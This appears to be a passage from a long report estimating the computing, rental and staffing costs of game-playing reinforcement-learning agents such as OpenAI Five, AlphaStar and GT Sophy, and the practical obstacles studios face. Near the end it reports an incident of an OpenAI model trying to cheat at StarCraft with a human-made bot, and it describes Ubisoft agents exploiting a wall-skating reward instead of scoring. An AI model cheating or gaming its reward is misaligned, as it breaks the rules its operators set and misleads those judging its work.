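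The 770 petaflop/s-days cover only the optimizers, the GPUs that updated the network. Berner and colleagues estimate that these took roughly 30% of the money spent on the run. The GPUs that chose the heroes' actions took about another 30%, the processors that ran the games 30%, and everything else, such as the machines that rated the agents, 10%. An estimate based only on the optimizers would therefore miss more than two thirds of the cost.

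To get from operations to dollars, it helps to start with Rerun, the second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch, because its machine count stayed constant. Its 512 optimizer GPUs ran for about 55 days, or 676,000 GPU-hours, and did 150 petaflop/s-days of work. If the GPUs worked at the same pace in the original run, then 770 petaflop/s-days took

676,000 × 770 ÷ 150 = 3.47 million GPU-hours

Over 180 days, that averages out at about 800 GPUs, which fits the published range of 480 to 1,536.

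OpenAI trained on Google's cloud. In June 2018, the month the run began, eWeek reported that Google charged $1.46 an hour for an Nvidia P100, a common data-centre GPU, or $0.43 if the customer accepted interruptions. If OpenAI's GPUs cost about as much as P100s, the optimizers would have cost $5.1 million at the higher rate or $1.5 million at the lower one. Dividing by 0.3 to include the other machines gives a total of $17 million or $5 million. The same method puts Rerun at $1.0 million to $3.3 million.

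The division by 0.3 is the weakest step, because the shares are round numbers and reflect whatever prices OpenAI paid. The count of operations is fairly reliable. Berner and colleagues put its uncertainty at 5–10%, mostly because it is unclear whether to count work such as logging.

### AlphaStar's three million dollars

DeepMind described AlphaStar's hardware exactly enough for a journalist to price it. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* multiplied 384 TPU devices by 44 days at Google's public rate of $8 an hour:

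384 × 44 × 24 × $8 = $3,244,032

The article called this "a price that only very few AI research labs can afford" and assumed DeepMind got a steep discount. DeepMind and Google belong to the same parent company, so the public rate mainly indicates what an outsider would have paid.

Even an outside customer could have paid less than the normal price by using interruptible TPUs, which Google Cloud (2018) introduced at a 70% discount. The same discount on the newer TPU model that AlphaStar used brought the rate down to $2.40 an hour. At that rate the run would cost about $970,000, provided that the training could continue after losing machines at short notice.

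Long contracts were also cheaper by the hour, but they would not have helped a studio that needed only one run. According to Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud*, a one-year commitment came with a 37% discount and cost $176,601 for the equivalent of four devices. AlphaStar would have needed 96 such contracts, costing $17 million in total, and the machines would have been free for other work during the 321 days left after training.

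The Register's estimate also omits the processors that ran StarCraft II. The league's 50,400 processor cores used 53 million core-hours over 44 days. OpenAI's figures suggest a rough price for these. Rerun had 100 processors for every optimizer GPU, and the two groups accounted for similar shares of the cost, so a processor must have cost about a hundredth as much as a GPU, or between 0.4 and 1.5 cents an hour. At that rate, running AlphaStar's games adds $230,000 to $780,000, which brings the total for the run to between $1.2 million and $4.0 million.

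At the public rate, the TPUs that trained the nine exploiters, which served as opponents, account for $2.4 million of the $3.2 million. A studio that could get useful opponents another way, for instance from its own players, would avoid the largest part of the cost.

Such estimates depend heavily on the method used. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, discusses two estimates for training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. One method gave $1.5 million and the other $35 million. The higher estimate used public cloud prices, which Epoch AI believes are at least twice what developers pay. The high ends of the ranges above probably overstate the cost for the same reason.

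### GT Sophy's one graphics chip

A GT Sophy time-trial agent trained for eight days on one Nvidia V100, or 192 GPU-hours, and a racing agent trained for seven to twelve days, or 168 to 288 GPU-hours. eWeek gives a 2018 price of $0.74 an hour for an interruptible V100, and the discount of up to 70% implies an ordinary rate of about $2.47. Training one racing agent would therefore cost between $124 and $711. Sony AI trained a separate agent for each of the three tracks, so all three would cost about $2,100 at the highest estimate.

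The supporting computers were just as modest. Wurman and colleagues used about two virtual processors to manage each of the 21 consoles and eight to assist the GPU. The total, about 50, is around a thousandth of what AlphaStar needed to run its games.

The published design also allows a rough estimate of the total number of operations. GT Sophy's final policy had four layers of 2,048 units, which gives about 12.6 million connections between layers, and its two critics were about the same size. Each update used 1,024 samples and took about 32 operations per connection and sample, counting every pass through the policy, the critics and the critics' slower-moving copies. That makes 4.1 × 10¹¹ operations per update. An epoch was 6,000 updates, and the published tests cover agents saved as late as about epoch 1,850:

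4.1 × 10¹¹ × 6,000 × 1,850 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

OpenAI Five's optimizers did about 14,000 times as much computation as the estimate for GT Sophy. That estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but OpenAI Five's total would still be thousands of times larger.

The consoles are harder to price, because nobody rented out PlayStation 4s by the hour for training. At an assumed $300 each, 21 would cost $6,300 to buy, several times as much as renting the GPU. A buyer would also have needed the interface that let GT Sophy read the state of the race and steer the car, which is switched off in the version of the game that customers buy. Outside Sony, Polyphony Digital has given it only to a small number of universities and research facilities.

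A hobbyist could therefore have afforded GT Sophy's computing but could not have trained the agent, because access to the game was scarce. Valve already provided an interface for anyone who wanted to write a Dota 2 bot, but the price of the machines kept others from repeating OpenAI's work.

This difference helps a studio that wants opponents for its own game, because the studio controls the code and can give itself access, although building an interface takes work. Sony AI dates the first experiments with Gran Turismo to around 2016, about four years before its own founding, and says that much of the early effort went into connecting the game to an outside agent.

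### The same runs at 2026 prices

Newer chips have made the neural-network part of such runs much cheaper. They do little for the part that consists of running the game.

Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* listed an A100, the GPU that came after the V100, at $2 an hour in 2026. Sony AI found that half an A100 could replace a V100, so training one racing agent would now cost about $170 to $290 if two runs shared a chip. Training would still take one to two weeks, because a faster GPU does not speed up the game.

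AlphaStar's TPU devices held four chips each, or 1,536 in total. Google lists a newer chip, the v5e, at $0.60 an hour. Swapping the chips one for one gives

1,536 × 44 × 24 × $0.60 = $973,000

This is less than a third of the 2019 public rate and happens to equal that year's interruptible rate. It is probably too high, because the newer chip is faster and fewer of them might be enough.

For OpenAI Five, it makes sense to price Rerun, since anyone repeating the work today would start from the finished design. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second at the reduced precision common in training. Epoch AI assumes that real training reaches 35% of a chip's maximum. On that assumption, Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days take about 33,000 A100-hours and cost $66,000. Doubling this to include the GPUs that choose actions gives $132,000. A recurrent network like OpenAI Five's may use the chip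 less efficiently, so the true cost could be a few times higher.

Running the games would still take 51,200 processors for 55 days, or 68 million processor-hours. At the 0.4 to 1.5 cents an hour estimated above, that would cost between $290,000 and $990,000, several times the price of the GPUs. In the original run, the games accounted for only about 30% of the cost, by OpenAI's figures. A studio planning such a run now could therefore save more by making its game run faster without graphics than by using a better GPU.

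### From one run to a whole project

All of the prices so far are for a single successful run. A project also pays for failed runs, the experiments that determine the design, and staff. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated these costs for four large language models. They assumed that developing such a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run. Pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the total cost.

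OpenAI Five may have gone well beyond that range. If Rerun counts as the final run, it and the original agent together used about six times as much computing as the final run alone. That total excludes small studies, false starts and abandoned attempts at surgery (moving a trained network to a new design). Berner and colleagues say to take the 770 petaflop/s-days with "a large grain of salt", because surgery makes it hard to say where one run ends and the next begins. If OpenAI had started afresh after five months, the project would have used the same amount of computing, but the published figure would have covered only the computing after the restart.

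Sony AI's experiments needed consoles more than GPUs. Over time it gained access to more than 1,000 PlayStation 4s in Sony's cloud-gaming network, enough for about 47 racing runs or 100 time-trial runs at once. In one published test, for example, the team compared five settings for how many real rewards the critic should add up before using its own estimate, and trained five agents with each. Those 25 runs, each lasting about eight days, would have taken about 200 days on ten consoles but only about eight on 250. The GPUs for all 25 would have cost about $12,000 at the ordinary rate.

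A studio that makes a PC game can often get the same effect by running more copies of the game on rented machines. A studio whose game runs only on a console has to find consoles. In Sony's case, a sister company already had them in data centres.

GT Sophy's largest expense was almost certainly people. Sony AI started in April 2020 with a team of a dozen, which had doubled by January 2021, and the agent won its rematch that October. If the team stayed at 12 until the end of 2020 and at 24 afterwards, the work took about 29 person-years. Cottier and colleagues assume a median of $330,000 a year for each full-time researcher or engineer, including benefits and shares. At that rate:

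29 × $330,000 ≈ $9.6 million

Sony AI may have paid much less than the assumed rate, which comes from American technology companies. But even at a third of that rate, the salaries come to more than $3 million, while the GPU time for the three winning agents cost at most about $2,100. A smaller team using published methods would need fewer person-years, because Sony AI spent part of its time inventing the training algorithm and building the software that connected the consoles. The smaller team would still need people who can design rewards and judge whether an agent behaves well.

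Staff and computing costs were closer at OpenAI. If all 25 people listed as authors on its paper had worked full-time during the ten months of training, they would have cost about $7 million at the same assumed rate, which is within the estimated price range of the run. This is only a rough estimate, because the project began before the run and not everybody worked on it full-time. Cottier and colleagues also warn that their pay figures are especially unreliable for OpenAI's early years.

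Author lists are a poor guide to staffing. The AlphaStar paper lists 42 authors, including the professional player TLO. The GT Sophy paper lists 27, but its acknowledgements also include thirteen people at Polyphony Digital who made the game, supported the project or organised the races, along with staff at the console network and a retired competitive driver.

The owners of the other two games also helped. AlphaStar gained its starting skill from Blizzard's recordings, Blizzard employees helped set the match conditions, and the company's matchmaking service supplied the opponents for the final test. OpenAI thanks Valve for support with Dota 2 and eight people at Google Cloud for support with the machines. Estimates based on rental prices leave out all of this help, and an outside team would have to pay for it or do without. A studio working on its own game has much of it in-house, but the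 programmers who know the game best are usually busy finishing it.

The "studios with limited resources" that EA mentions would therefore face different obstacles with these systems. A small studio could not afford OpenAI Five's machines, and AlphaStar's would use up a large part of its budget. It could easily rent GT Sophy's GPU but could not hire two dozen specialists for a year and a half.

### Paying again when the game changes

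A studio may have to pay for training more than once, because developers keep changing their games before and after release. OpenAI made about twenty major changes to its agent or the game during the project. Training from scratch after each one, if every run had matched Rerun, would have taken 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about four times what OpenAI Five used, and cost between $19 million and $66 million. Surgery avoided most of that expense. DeepMind kept AlphaStar on the old maps. Another full league run for Blizzard's new maps would have cost up to $3.2 million in TPU time, though a shorter run starting from the finished agents might have been enough.

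Retraining one GT Sophy agent costs a few hundred dollars, but each agent handled only one car on one track. A game with 300 cars and ten tracks has 3,000 pairings. At $415 to $711 each, separate agents for all of them would cost $1.2 million to $2.1 million in GPU time, about as much as AlphaStar's TPUs at a discounted rate. The number of consoles needed would be a bigger problem. With 1,000 consoles, a studio could train 47 agents at a time, so even at seven days each, the work would take 64 rounds, or almost fifteen months. A physics update during that time could make the earliest agents obsolete before the last ones were ready.

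## How much cheaper has strong play become?

Beating StarCraft II's built-in AI quickly became cheap. By 2018, an agent trained on one machine with four GPUs could win more than 90% of its games against the strongest level that doesn't cheat. Professional-level play has also become cheaper, but by less than the newer agents' developers suggest. Those agents learned from a fraction of AlphaStar's games, but renting the machines to train them would have cost roughly half to four-fifths as much as training AlphaStar to play one race.

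### Beating only the built-in AI

In 2017, standard agents failed against the easiest built-in AI even when rewarded with the game's running score, according to *StarCraft II*. A year later, *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reported win rates of over 99% against level 1 and over 93% against level 7, the Elite bot. Training took days on a machine with four GPUs and 48 processor threads. At 2018 prices for a P100, five days on four GPUs would have cost about $200 to $700.

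They did this largely by giving the agent fewer and bigger decisions. To build a barracks, a player selects a worker, picks the building and chooses where to put it. If each step had 20 options, an untrained agent would face 8,000 sequences, nearly all of them useless. A macro-action bundles the whole sequence into one choice. In a later paper from the same group, *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, Liu, Pang and colleagues extracted macro-actions from expert players' games, which cut the number of possible actions by an order of magnitude.

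The agent was also hierarchical, with one network choosing among others. Suppose a game takes 600 macro-actions, and an upper network decides every 20 macro-actions whether to build up the economy or fight. The upper network then makes only 30 decisions per game, so it is much easier to work out which ones led to the win. Training started against the easiest opponent and moved on to harder ones, so the agent won often enough at each stage to learn.

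The agent achieved this on a small map with a restricted set of units, and it could do only what its macro-actions allowed. The game's studio would have to add actions for every new unit.

A single network without such a hierarchy can also learn on modest hardware, but the results were weaker. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) first trained its agents on human games, then used reinforcement learning to improve them in all three experiments. The finished agents could compete with some of the built-in bots, and one that had trained only against the Easy Zerg bot was moderately effective even against the Hard one. Training still took several days on one map, which limited how many experiments the researchers could run, and that limit would matter more to a studio than the price of the GPUs.

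An agent can also beat the built-in AI without any training. *TStarBots* (2018), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes one agent trained by reinforcement learning and another that followed hand-written rules. Both beat all ten levels of the built-in AI, including the three that cheat, in Zerg-versus-Zerg games on one map. A weak built-in AI is therefore poor evidence that a game's developers need machine learning. They may have stopped improving the rules once the opponent was good enough for most customers.

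### Why a smaller league didn't work

Competing with professionals still takes a lot of hardware. Tencent's *TStarBot-X*, a StarCraft II agent, began as an attempt to repeat AlphaStar's method on fewer machines. It trained for 57 days on 144 V100 GPUs and 13,440 processor cores, playing only Zerg against Zerg on a single map.

A direct copy of AlphaStar's league failed at this scale. AlphaStar regularly reset its exploiters, the agents that searched for weaknesses in the others, to the imitation agent. On Tencent's hardware, one cycle between resets would have taken more than ten days. Shorter cycles produced exploiters too weak to challenge the main agent, which had kept training. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the league used few types of unit.

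Tencent made three main changes. Some exploiters now started from an earlier exploiter that was winning 20–50% of its games against the main agent, so they kept what it had learned. Others started from networks fine-tuned on human games with a particular unit or strategy, so they didn't have to discover it. The main agent also received a few hand-written hints, such as to build a hydralisk den or a spire after seeing enemy aircraft. A person can read this in the manual, but an agent learning by trial and error might try the right response only once in thousands of steps.

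Another efficiency gain came in the imitation stage and needed no extra hardware. Recorded games consist largely of waiting and a general-purpose command whose effect depends on context. The researchers sampled fewer examples of these and up to ten times as many of rare commands. This raised the imitation agent's win rate against the Elite bot from 68% to 85%, and fine-tuning on strong players' games raised it to 90%.

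The finished agents won all 24 games against two players ranked Master, the league below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. The results against the Masters are weaker evidence of the agents' skill, because neither player specialised in Zerg, the race they had to play. Both Grandmasters played Zerg as a main race. The one who won a game said the agent was "not good at multitasking". Like the early AlphaStar, the agent saw all visible units without moving a camera.

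### How few recordings are enough

StarCraft Commander (SCC), built by the Beijing company inspir.ai, faced stronger human opponents. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports that the agent, trained to play Terran, beat two top professionals, each by two games to none. It also won five-game series against players from the Diamond league up to Grandmaster.

The most useful result for a studio is that the skill of the recorded players mattered more than the number of games. Imitation agents trained with the same settings on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 recorded games all reached a peak win rate of slightly over 70% against the Elite bot. About 17,000 games by stronger players gave a peak of around 85%, about ten points higher than a similar number from the wider group. The largest collection helped only when each update also used more examples. The best agent trained on the full collection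 in this way, then on 3,458 games won by very strong players, and beat the Elite bot in over 97% of games.

A studio could plausibly collect 5,000 good games during a public test. But the agent trained on the smallest collection got worse soon after its peak, probably because it had begun to memorise the recordings, so a studio would have to stop training at the right time. Wang and colleagues say that earlier versions of their network did worse even with more data. They credit the improvement to the final design, which treats the player's own units, enemy units and neutral objects as separate groups.

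SCC's network had 49 million parameters, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million. During reinforcement learning, each SCC agent ran 1,000 games at once, compared with 16,000 for AlphaStar, and processed about 800 steps a second, compared with 50,000. Each SCC agent played the equivalent of 30 years of StarCraft, compared with 200 years for AlphaStar. Depending on the measure, SCC used roughly a seventh to a sixtieth of AlphaStar's experience.

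Four games against professionals are very little evidence, and the match conditions favoured the agent. A later Tencent team points out that SCC had no limit on its actions per minute and far exceeded human speed. Critics raised the same objection to AlphaStar's first matches. SCC is therefore better evidence that an agent can be trained cheaply than that it can learn strategic skill cheaply.

### Better exploiters and longer matches

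That later team, Huang, Wu and colleagues, describes its agent, ROA-Star, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. ROA-Star played Protoss against Protoss on one map after 50 days of league training. The team found that exploiters like AlphaStar's gradually stopped finding weaknesses in the other agents. They suggest that those agents may become too strong for an exploiter that searches the whole range of strategies without guidance.

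ROA-Star assigns its exploiters specific strategies. One kind starts as a copy of the latest main agent and practises just one of that agent's most successful strategies, to test whether better unit control can beat the original. Another kind starts from the imitation agent and follows a human strategy that the main agent carries out badly. Its reward counts correctly built units and buildings only up to the first mistake. Otherwise, the exploiter could collect most of the reward by building the common items and leaving out the one the strategy depends on.

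The agent also learned to guess what its opponent was building out of sight, and received a reward when scouting improved the guess. This addresses a weakness of AlphaStar, which rarely scouted. AlphaStar lost to Grandmaster players who used a cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers built near the enemy base. In one test, an agent with this training won 52% of games against a particular stalker strategy, compared with 22% for an agent without it.

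Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's method and ran it for ten days on the same machines as their own agent, ROA-Star. Each agent was then tested against opponents from both leagues. Against its hardest opponent, the rebuilt agent won 1% of games, while ROA-Star won 44%. Their average win rates were much closer, at 70% and 84%. ROA-Star's better exploiters mainly removed the bad matchups where a player would look for an easy win.

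The tests against people were also more demanding than AlphaStar's or SCC's. Three professionals each played 20 games against the same agent and were encouraged to try different strategies and look for weaknesses. The agent drew 10–10 with two of them and beat the third 12–8. It also beat herO, then ranked second in the world among Protoss players, 3–2.

ROA-Star led all three professionals at first, but its win rate fell as they got to know it. It must have lost most of its later games against the two who finished level after twenty games. This partly answers whether professionals can catch up with a fixed agent when they have weeks to study it, which AlphaStar's and GT Sophy's opponents never had. Twenty games weren't enough, though, to find a strategy that won every time. Huang and colleagues call the agent superhuman, but 32 wins in 60 games against players ranked 19th, 25th and 39th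 for their race better supports "professional level".

### Fewer games, but not a much smaller bill

*TStarBot-X* and the ROA-Star paper both describe their computing as orders of magnitude below AlphaStar's. This is roughly true of TStarBot-X's number of games, but the estimates below suggest that neither agent's computing was orders of magnitude cheaper. The estimates use the same 2018 and 2019 rental prices as before and compare each agent with a third of AlphaStar's league, since AlphaStar learned three races.

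| System | Accelerators | Processor cores | Days | Estimated rental price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, one race | 128 TPU devices | 16,800 | 44 | $0.4–1.3 million |
| TStarBot-X | 144 GPUs | 13,440 | 57 | $0.2–0.8 million |
| ROA-Star, assuming four agents in training | 256 GPUs | 18,400 | 50 | $0.3–1.1 million |

The ROA-Star paper gives 64 GPUs and 4,600 CPU cores for each agent in training. The table assumes four such agents, the number AlphaStar had per race. The published figures per agent are 64 GPUs for ROA-Star and 256 TPU cores for AlphaStar, a factor of four, but ROA-Star used slightly more CPU cores.

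Tencent's hardware also processed less than a quarter as many steps per dollar as AlphaStar's, although AlphaStar's network was seven times larger. A GPU in the TStarBot-X run processed 210 steps a second, and a V100 cost up to $2.47 an hour. One of AlphaStar's TPU cores processed 390 steps a second and cost $1 an hour, based on a price of $8 for an eight-core device. This less efficient computing offset most of what Tencent saved by playing fewer games.

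Any of these runs would still be a significant expense for a small studio. It could save the most by training one race instead of three, as shown in the first column of the table.

### More heroes in Honor of Kings

Tencent also trained agents for Honor of Kings, its own five-against-five game similar to Dota 2. Yin and colleagues report that the agent JueWu won 95.2% of its matches against professionals. Its network has 17 million parameters, about a ninth as many as OpenAI Five's. A small network is cheap to run, but training it can still be expensive because the agent still has to play the games.

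JueWu's training offers a way to add heroes without making learning too slow, which OpenAI never found. Tencent first trained several teacher agents, each with a fixed, balanced line-up of heroes. It then trained one student network to reproduce the teachers' choices and their estimates of who was winning, which is called distillation. The student practised with random line-ups only after that. Tencent used human games only to identify balanced line-ups.

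Yin and colleagues credit JueWu with playing the game without a restricted selection of heroes. That seems too generous. They put the number of possible team pairings at more than 10¹¹, and a pool of 40 heroes gives

40! ÷ (5! × 5! × 30!) ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹

OpenAI Five's 17 heroes gave 4.9 million pairings by the same formula. JueWu's hero pool was therefore far larger than OpenAI Five's, but it probably still left out many of the game's heroes.

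### What a million steps a second can and cannot do

Making the game itself run faster also cuts costs. PufferLib, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, can train agents at about a million steps a second on one machine. It uses small games written for speed, which draw no graphics during training. Many copies run side by side, and the network processes their observations together. GT Sophy's 1.6 billion steps would take about 27 minutes at a million steps a second.

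A commercial game rarely comes close. EA's football game supplied about 120 samples a second for training its goalkeeper. If the computer alternates between playing and learning, the time per step is

time per step = 1 ÷ (game's steps per second) + 1 ÷ (learner's steps per second)

With a learner that handles 10,000 steps a second, each step takes 8.33 + 0.10 = 8.43 milliseconds. With one that handles a million, each step takes 8.33 milliseconds. Making the learning software a hundred times faster therefore saves about 1% of the time, or none if playing and learning already happen at once. At 120 samples a second, 1.6 billion steps would take 154 days.

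Running more copies of the game helps, but EA got its 120 samples a second from five copies, so a million a second would take almost 42,000. A studio gains more from a version of its game that runs without graphics and faster than real time, as long as the physics and rules stay the same. It could also first train the agent in a simplified imitation of the game, but the agent would learn the imitation's mistakes and need more training in the real game to unlearn them.

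### Models that have already seen other games

Each agent discussed so far learned a single game, either from scratch or from recordings of that game. A general game-playing model spreads the cost of training over many games. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, presented in November 2025, builds on the company's Gemini language model and follows instructions in three-dimensional games. It works from the screen image and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. ByteDance's Game-TARS also uses a keyboard and mouse. NitroGen, from Nvidia and its partners, learned by imitation from 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos that showed the player's controller inputs.

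This could save a studio the most awkward part of the work, connecting an agent to the inside of a game. It could also supply sensible behaviour before the game has any players. But tests of these models mainly measured whether they could complete tasks, such as reaching a place or defeating an enemy, which is a different skill from beating a good player who is trying to win.

There is little evidence from competitive games. The results of the language-model agent JEV-Star, for instance, rest on three games at StarCraft II's levels 7 and 8. In October 2026, *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tried to gain an advantage by using a human-made bot. One incident cannot show how well the model plays by itself, but it illustrates how such a model could be used more cheaply, by having it find or write a specialised program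 that then plays without it.

The most prominent planned test against professionals is in League of Legends, another five-against-five game. On November 25, 2025, Elon Musk proposed a match in 2026 between the best human team and Grok 5, a model from his company xAI. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reports that the model would see the game only through a camera, and that its reaction time and click rate would stay within average human limits. These conditions are stricter than those for OpenAI Five, which received its data directly from the game. Outlook Respawn's *Faker confident that T1 can beat Musk's Grok 5 AI* (2025) reports that Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, the star of the champion team T1, said in December 2025 that he believed his team would win. The match had apparently not taken place by early December 2026.

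### The price of a decision

General models save on training but cost more to run. A network performs roughly two operations per parameter for each piece of input, so we can estimate the computation needed for a decision from the model's size and the amount of input. GT Sophy's policy has 12.6 million parameters and processes one list of numbers, which takes about 25 million operations. A large model splits its input into small pieces called tokens, and a single picture may need a few hundred.

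The estimates below assume ten decisions a second and an A100 at $2 an hour, working at 35% of its maximum speed. The two larger models are invented examples.

| Model | Operations per decision | Computing for one hour of play |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy's policy | 2.5 × 10⁷ | Less than a thousandth of a cent |
| 500 million parameters, 256 tokens | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | About 5 cents |
| 10 billion parameters, 300 tokens | 6 × 10¹² | About $1.10 |

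The largest model uses about 240,000 times as many operations per decision as GT Sophy. The difference in cost is probably greater, because a language model generates its answer one token at a time, which uses the chip inefficiently. If a million customers each played against such a model for an hour a day, the computing would cost at least $1.1 million a day.

A small policy can run on the customer's own machine at no cost to the studio. Even TStarBot-X, which had to track up to 600 units, played some of its matches on a laptop with a GeForce GTX 1650, an inexpensive graphics card. Its responses took an average of 134 milliseconds on top of the pauses it chose. A language model in a data centre would have to respond about as quickly, including network delay.

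A studio could avoid much of the expense by having the large model choose only the plan and leaving the movements to a small network or a script. At one plan every ten seconds, the cost falls from $1.10 to about one cent an hour. The studio still has to build the part that carries out the plan, which in a fast game requires most of the skill.

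## Why do most studios not train their opponents this way?

Most games change faster than a studio could retrain a strong opponent, and designers cannot directly edit a trained network. More computing power would speed up retraining but do little to make the network easier to edit.

Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann conducted the seventeen interviews that supplied several earlier examples. They worked from a list of topics but could ask follow-up questions, and then sorted the answers into recurring themes. Interviewees described problems at every stage, from designing an agent to building and evaluating it. Some problems, such as games that supply only a few samples a second, affect reinforcement learning most, but the researchers present the themes as open problems for agents made by any method. The interviews identify obstacles, but seventeen are too few to show how common those obstacles are.

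Recent surveys of developers mostly cover generative AI, so they address the question only indirectly. The Game Developers Conference (GDC) surveyed more than 2,300 people for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). Of the 36% who used generative AI at work, 22% used it for testing or debugging and only 5%, less than 2% of everyone surveyed, used it for features that players encounter. Google Cloud's *AI meets the games industry* (2025), based on 615 developers in five countries, found most of them positive about generative AI but hesitant about data and ownership rights. Google sells such tools, though, and 52% of GDC's respondents thought generative AI was harming the industry. The worry about ownership applies less to reinforcement learning, because an agent that practises in the studio's own game produces its own data.

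### EA's trained test bots

EA has published the most detailed account of what goes wrong. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) describes adding trained agents to the scripted bots that test unfinished games. EA had a strong reason to automate this work, because testing all 601 features of Battlefield V by hand would have taken about half a million hours, or 300 working years.

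The scripts worked poorly for the helicopters in Battlefield 2042, which even expert players found very hard to steer before release, and for the zero-gravity sections of the horror game Dead Space. EA trained networks to control these movements and still used the scripts to choose where to go. The team started with a rough prototype in a different game engine, then moved to a flat test level in the real engine, with the scenery removed, and finally to the full game.

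A test bot is easier to build than an opponent because nobody has to enjoy playing against it. Even so, the team concluded that bringing reinforcement learning into production was possible but difficult.

### Games that cannot be rushed

A studio can collect experience faster by speeding up the game's clock, but the game may stop working properly. When Gillberg and colleagues tried this, parked helicopters fell through the ground. An agent trained in that version would learn to fly in a game where the ground isn't solid. A common cause of such failures is that a physics engine checks for collisions only at intervals. With 60 checks a second, an object falling at 10 metres a second moves 17 centimetres between checks. If each interval covers ten times as much game time, the object moves 1.7 metres and can pass through a floor without the engine detecting a collision.

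Roller Champions, Ubisoft's three-against-three skating game, avoided this problem. Each step advances its rules and physics by the same amount of game time, no matter how fast the steps run. Iskander, Alonso and colleagues could therefore speed the game up without losing accuracy. They also removed the graphics and networking and ran 3 to 15 copies at once (*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, 2020). Building a game this way from the start is much easier than converting it later.

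Putting more agents into each copy also helps, if the game allows it. Battlefield 2042 is designed for many players, so EA could train 250 agents at once on five servers. Dead Space is designed for a single player, and EA could train only seven agents at once. Both games run on the same engine, so the difference came largely from their design.

For its sword-fighting game For Honor, Ubisoft ran ten duels in each copy of the game and four copies at double speed on one machine, which is equivalent to 80 duels at normal speed (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2023, *Minimax Exploiter*). An agent could choose an action every tenth of a second, so counting one fighter per duel, the machine produced at most 800 decisions a second. The real number was lower because the game rejects commands while a fighter is in the middle of a move.

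### A studio with four machines

Suppose a studio has four machines. Each runs five copies of the game at twice the normal speed, with one learning agent per copy that makes ten decisions per second of game time:

4 machines × 5 copies × 2 × 10 = 400 environment steps a second

Suppose also that the game changes every two weeks, each change makes the old agent useless, and training restarts immediately. If training takes T days, the studio has an up-to-date agent for a fraction 1 − T/14 of the time, or never if T is more than 14.

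| Steps needed | Time to collect them | Share of time with an up-to-date agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 42 minutes | More than 99% |
| 10 million | 6.9 hours | 98% |
| 100 million | 2.9 days | 79% |
| 1 billion | 28.9 days | None |

On the original four machines, the billion-step run would be 48% complete when the game changed. Nine machines would finish it in just under 13 days, leaving the studio about a day to use the agent before the game changed. Finishing in three days would take 39 machines, and in a 12-hour night, 232. GT Sophy's 1.6 billion steps would take the original four machines 46 days.

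The table covers only one attempt. If the designers dislike the result, they have to change the reward and train again, and they cannot plan a third attempt until they have seen the result of the second. Three attempts at 100 million steps each would take 8.7 days, which leaves little more than five days of the cycle for testing and using the agent.

It also includes only the time spent playing. Sestini and colleagues trained their goalkeeper on 600,000 steps. Their machine could produce that many in under an hour and a half, but training took 18 to 24 hours. Updating the networks and setting up each practice situation presumably took much of the remaining time.

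Roller Champions shows that retraining can fit a studio's schedule. Ubisoft needed one to four days to train a new model after each change to the game. Training took about an hour per million steps, and the agents began to coordinate at around 30 million. Ubisoft sometimes preferred the agents saved at 30 to 40 million steps to those saved at 60 million, because the later ones were more predictable. At EA, Sestini and colleagues aim for a shorter wait, so that a developer can start training at the end of one working day and use the agent the next morning.

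At the other extreme, the engineer whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed started with five samples a second. A billion steps at that speed would take more than six years.

### Why changes to the game spoil an agent

A policy fits the version of the game it was trained on. Suppose a helicopter agent has learned that 60% throttle keeps it level, and a programmer then makes the engine stronger. The same throttle now makes the helicopter climb. The agent may correct for this, but it soon reaches speeds and angles that were rare in training, where its corrections may be poor.

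Gillberg and colleagues consider it almost certain that a model trained early in development will need retraining. Retraining may also require changes to the observations, the rewards and the learning algorithm's settings. They advise teams to copy the most stable version of the game and accept no updates until training works. This gives the researchers a fixed version to work with, but the agent learns an old version while the rest of the studio keeps changing the game.

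Imitation learning does not avoid the problem, because a change to the game can also make recordings of human play obsolete. EA considered imitation for the helicopters, but they were still so hard to control that people could not easily record good flights for the agent to copy.

Some changes do less harm. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019), another paper from EA, notes that a game's artwork can change overnight. An agent that works from the picture on the screen might need retraining, but one that receives positions and speeds from the game would not. If the programmers add new kinds of information or new actions, the studio needs to train a new network or use something like OpenAI's surgery.

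### The work of writing rewards

A reward function is usually short, but every term needs a weight, and a bad weight can ruin the agent. EA's helicopter agents earned rewards for approaching the next waypoint, facing it, staying near the direct route and arriving. They lost points for flying sideways or upside down. The agent also needs information about whatever each term rewards or penalizes. If it loses points for hitting the ground but receives no information about its height, the penalty seems random and disrupts what it has already learned.

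At Ubisoft, Iskander and colleagues wanted their agents to skate on the arena walls, so they gave the player with the ball up to 0.003 points for it. Passing a checkpoint earned at least 0.05 points and scoring earned 2. If the wall reward applied at every step, 17 steps at the top of the wall could be worth more than a checkpoint. The agents stopped trying to score and skated on the walls instead. Rewards for passing the ball failed in a similar way. The agents learned to skate on the walls and pass without specific rewards once the researchers rewarded only checkpoints and goals and penalised each team when its opponents earned points.

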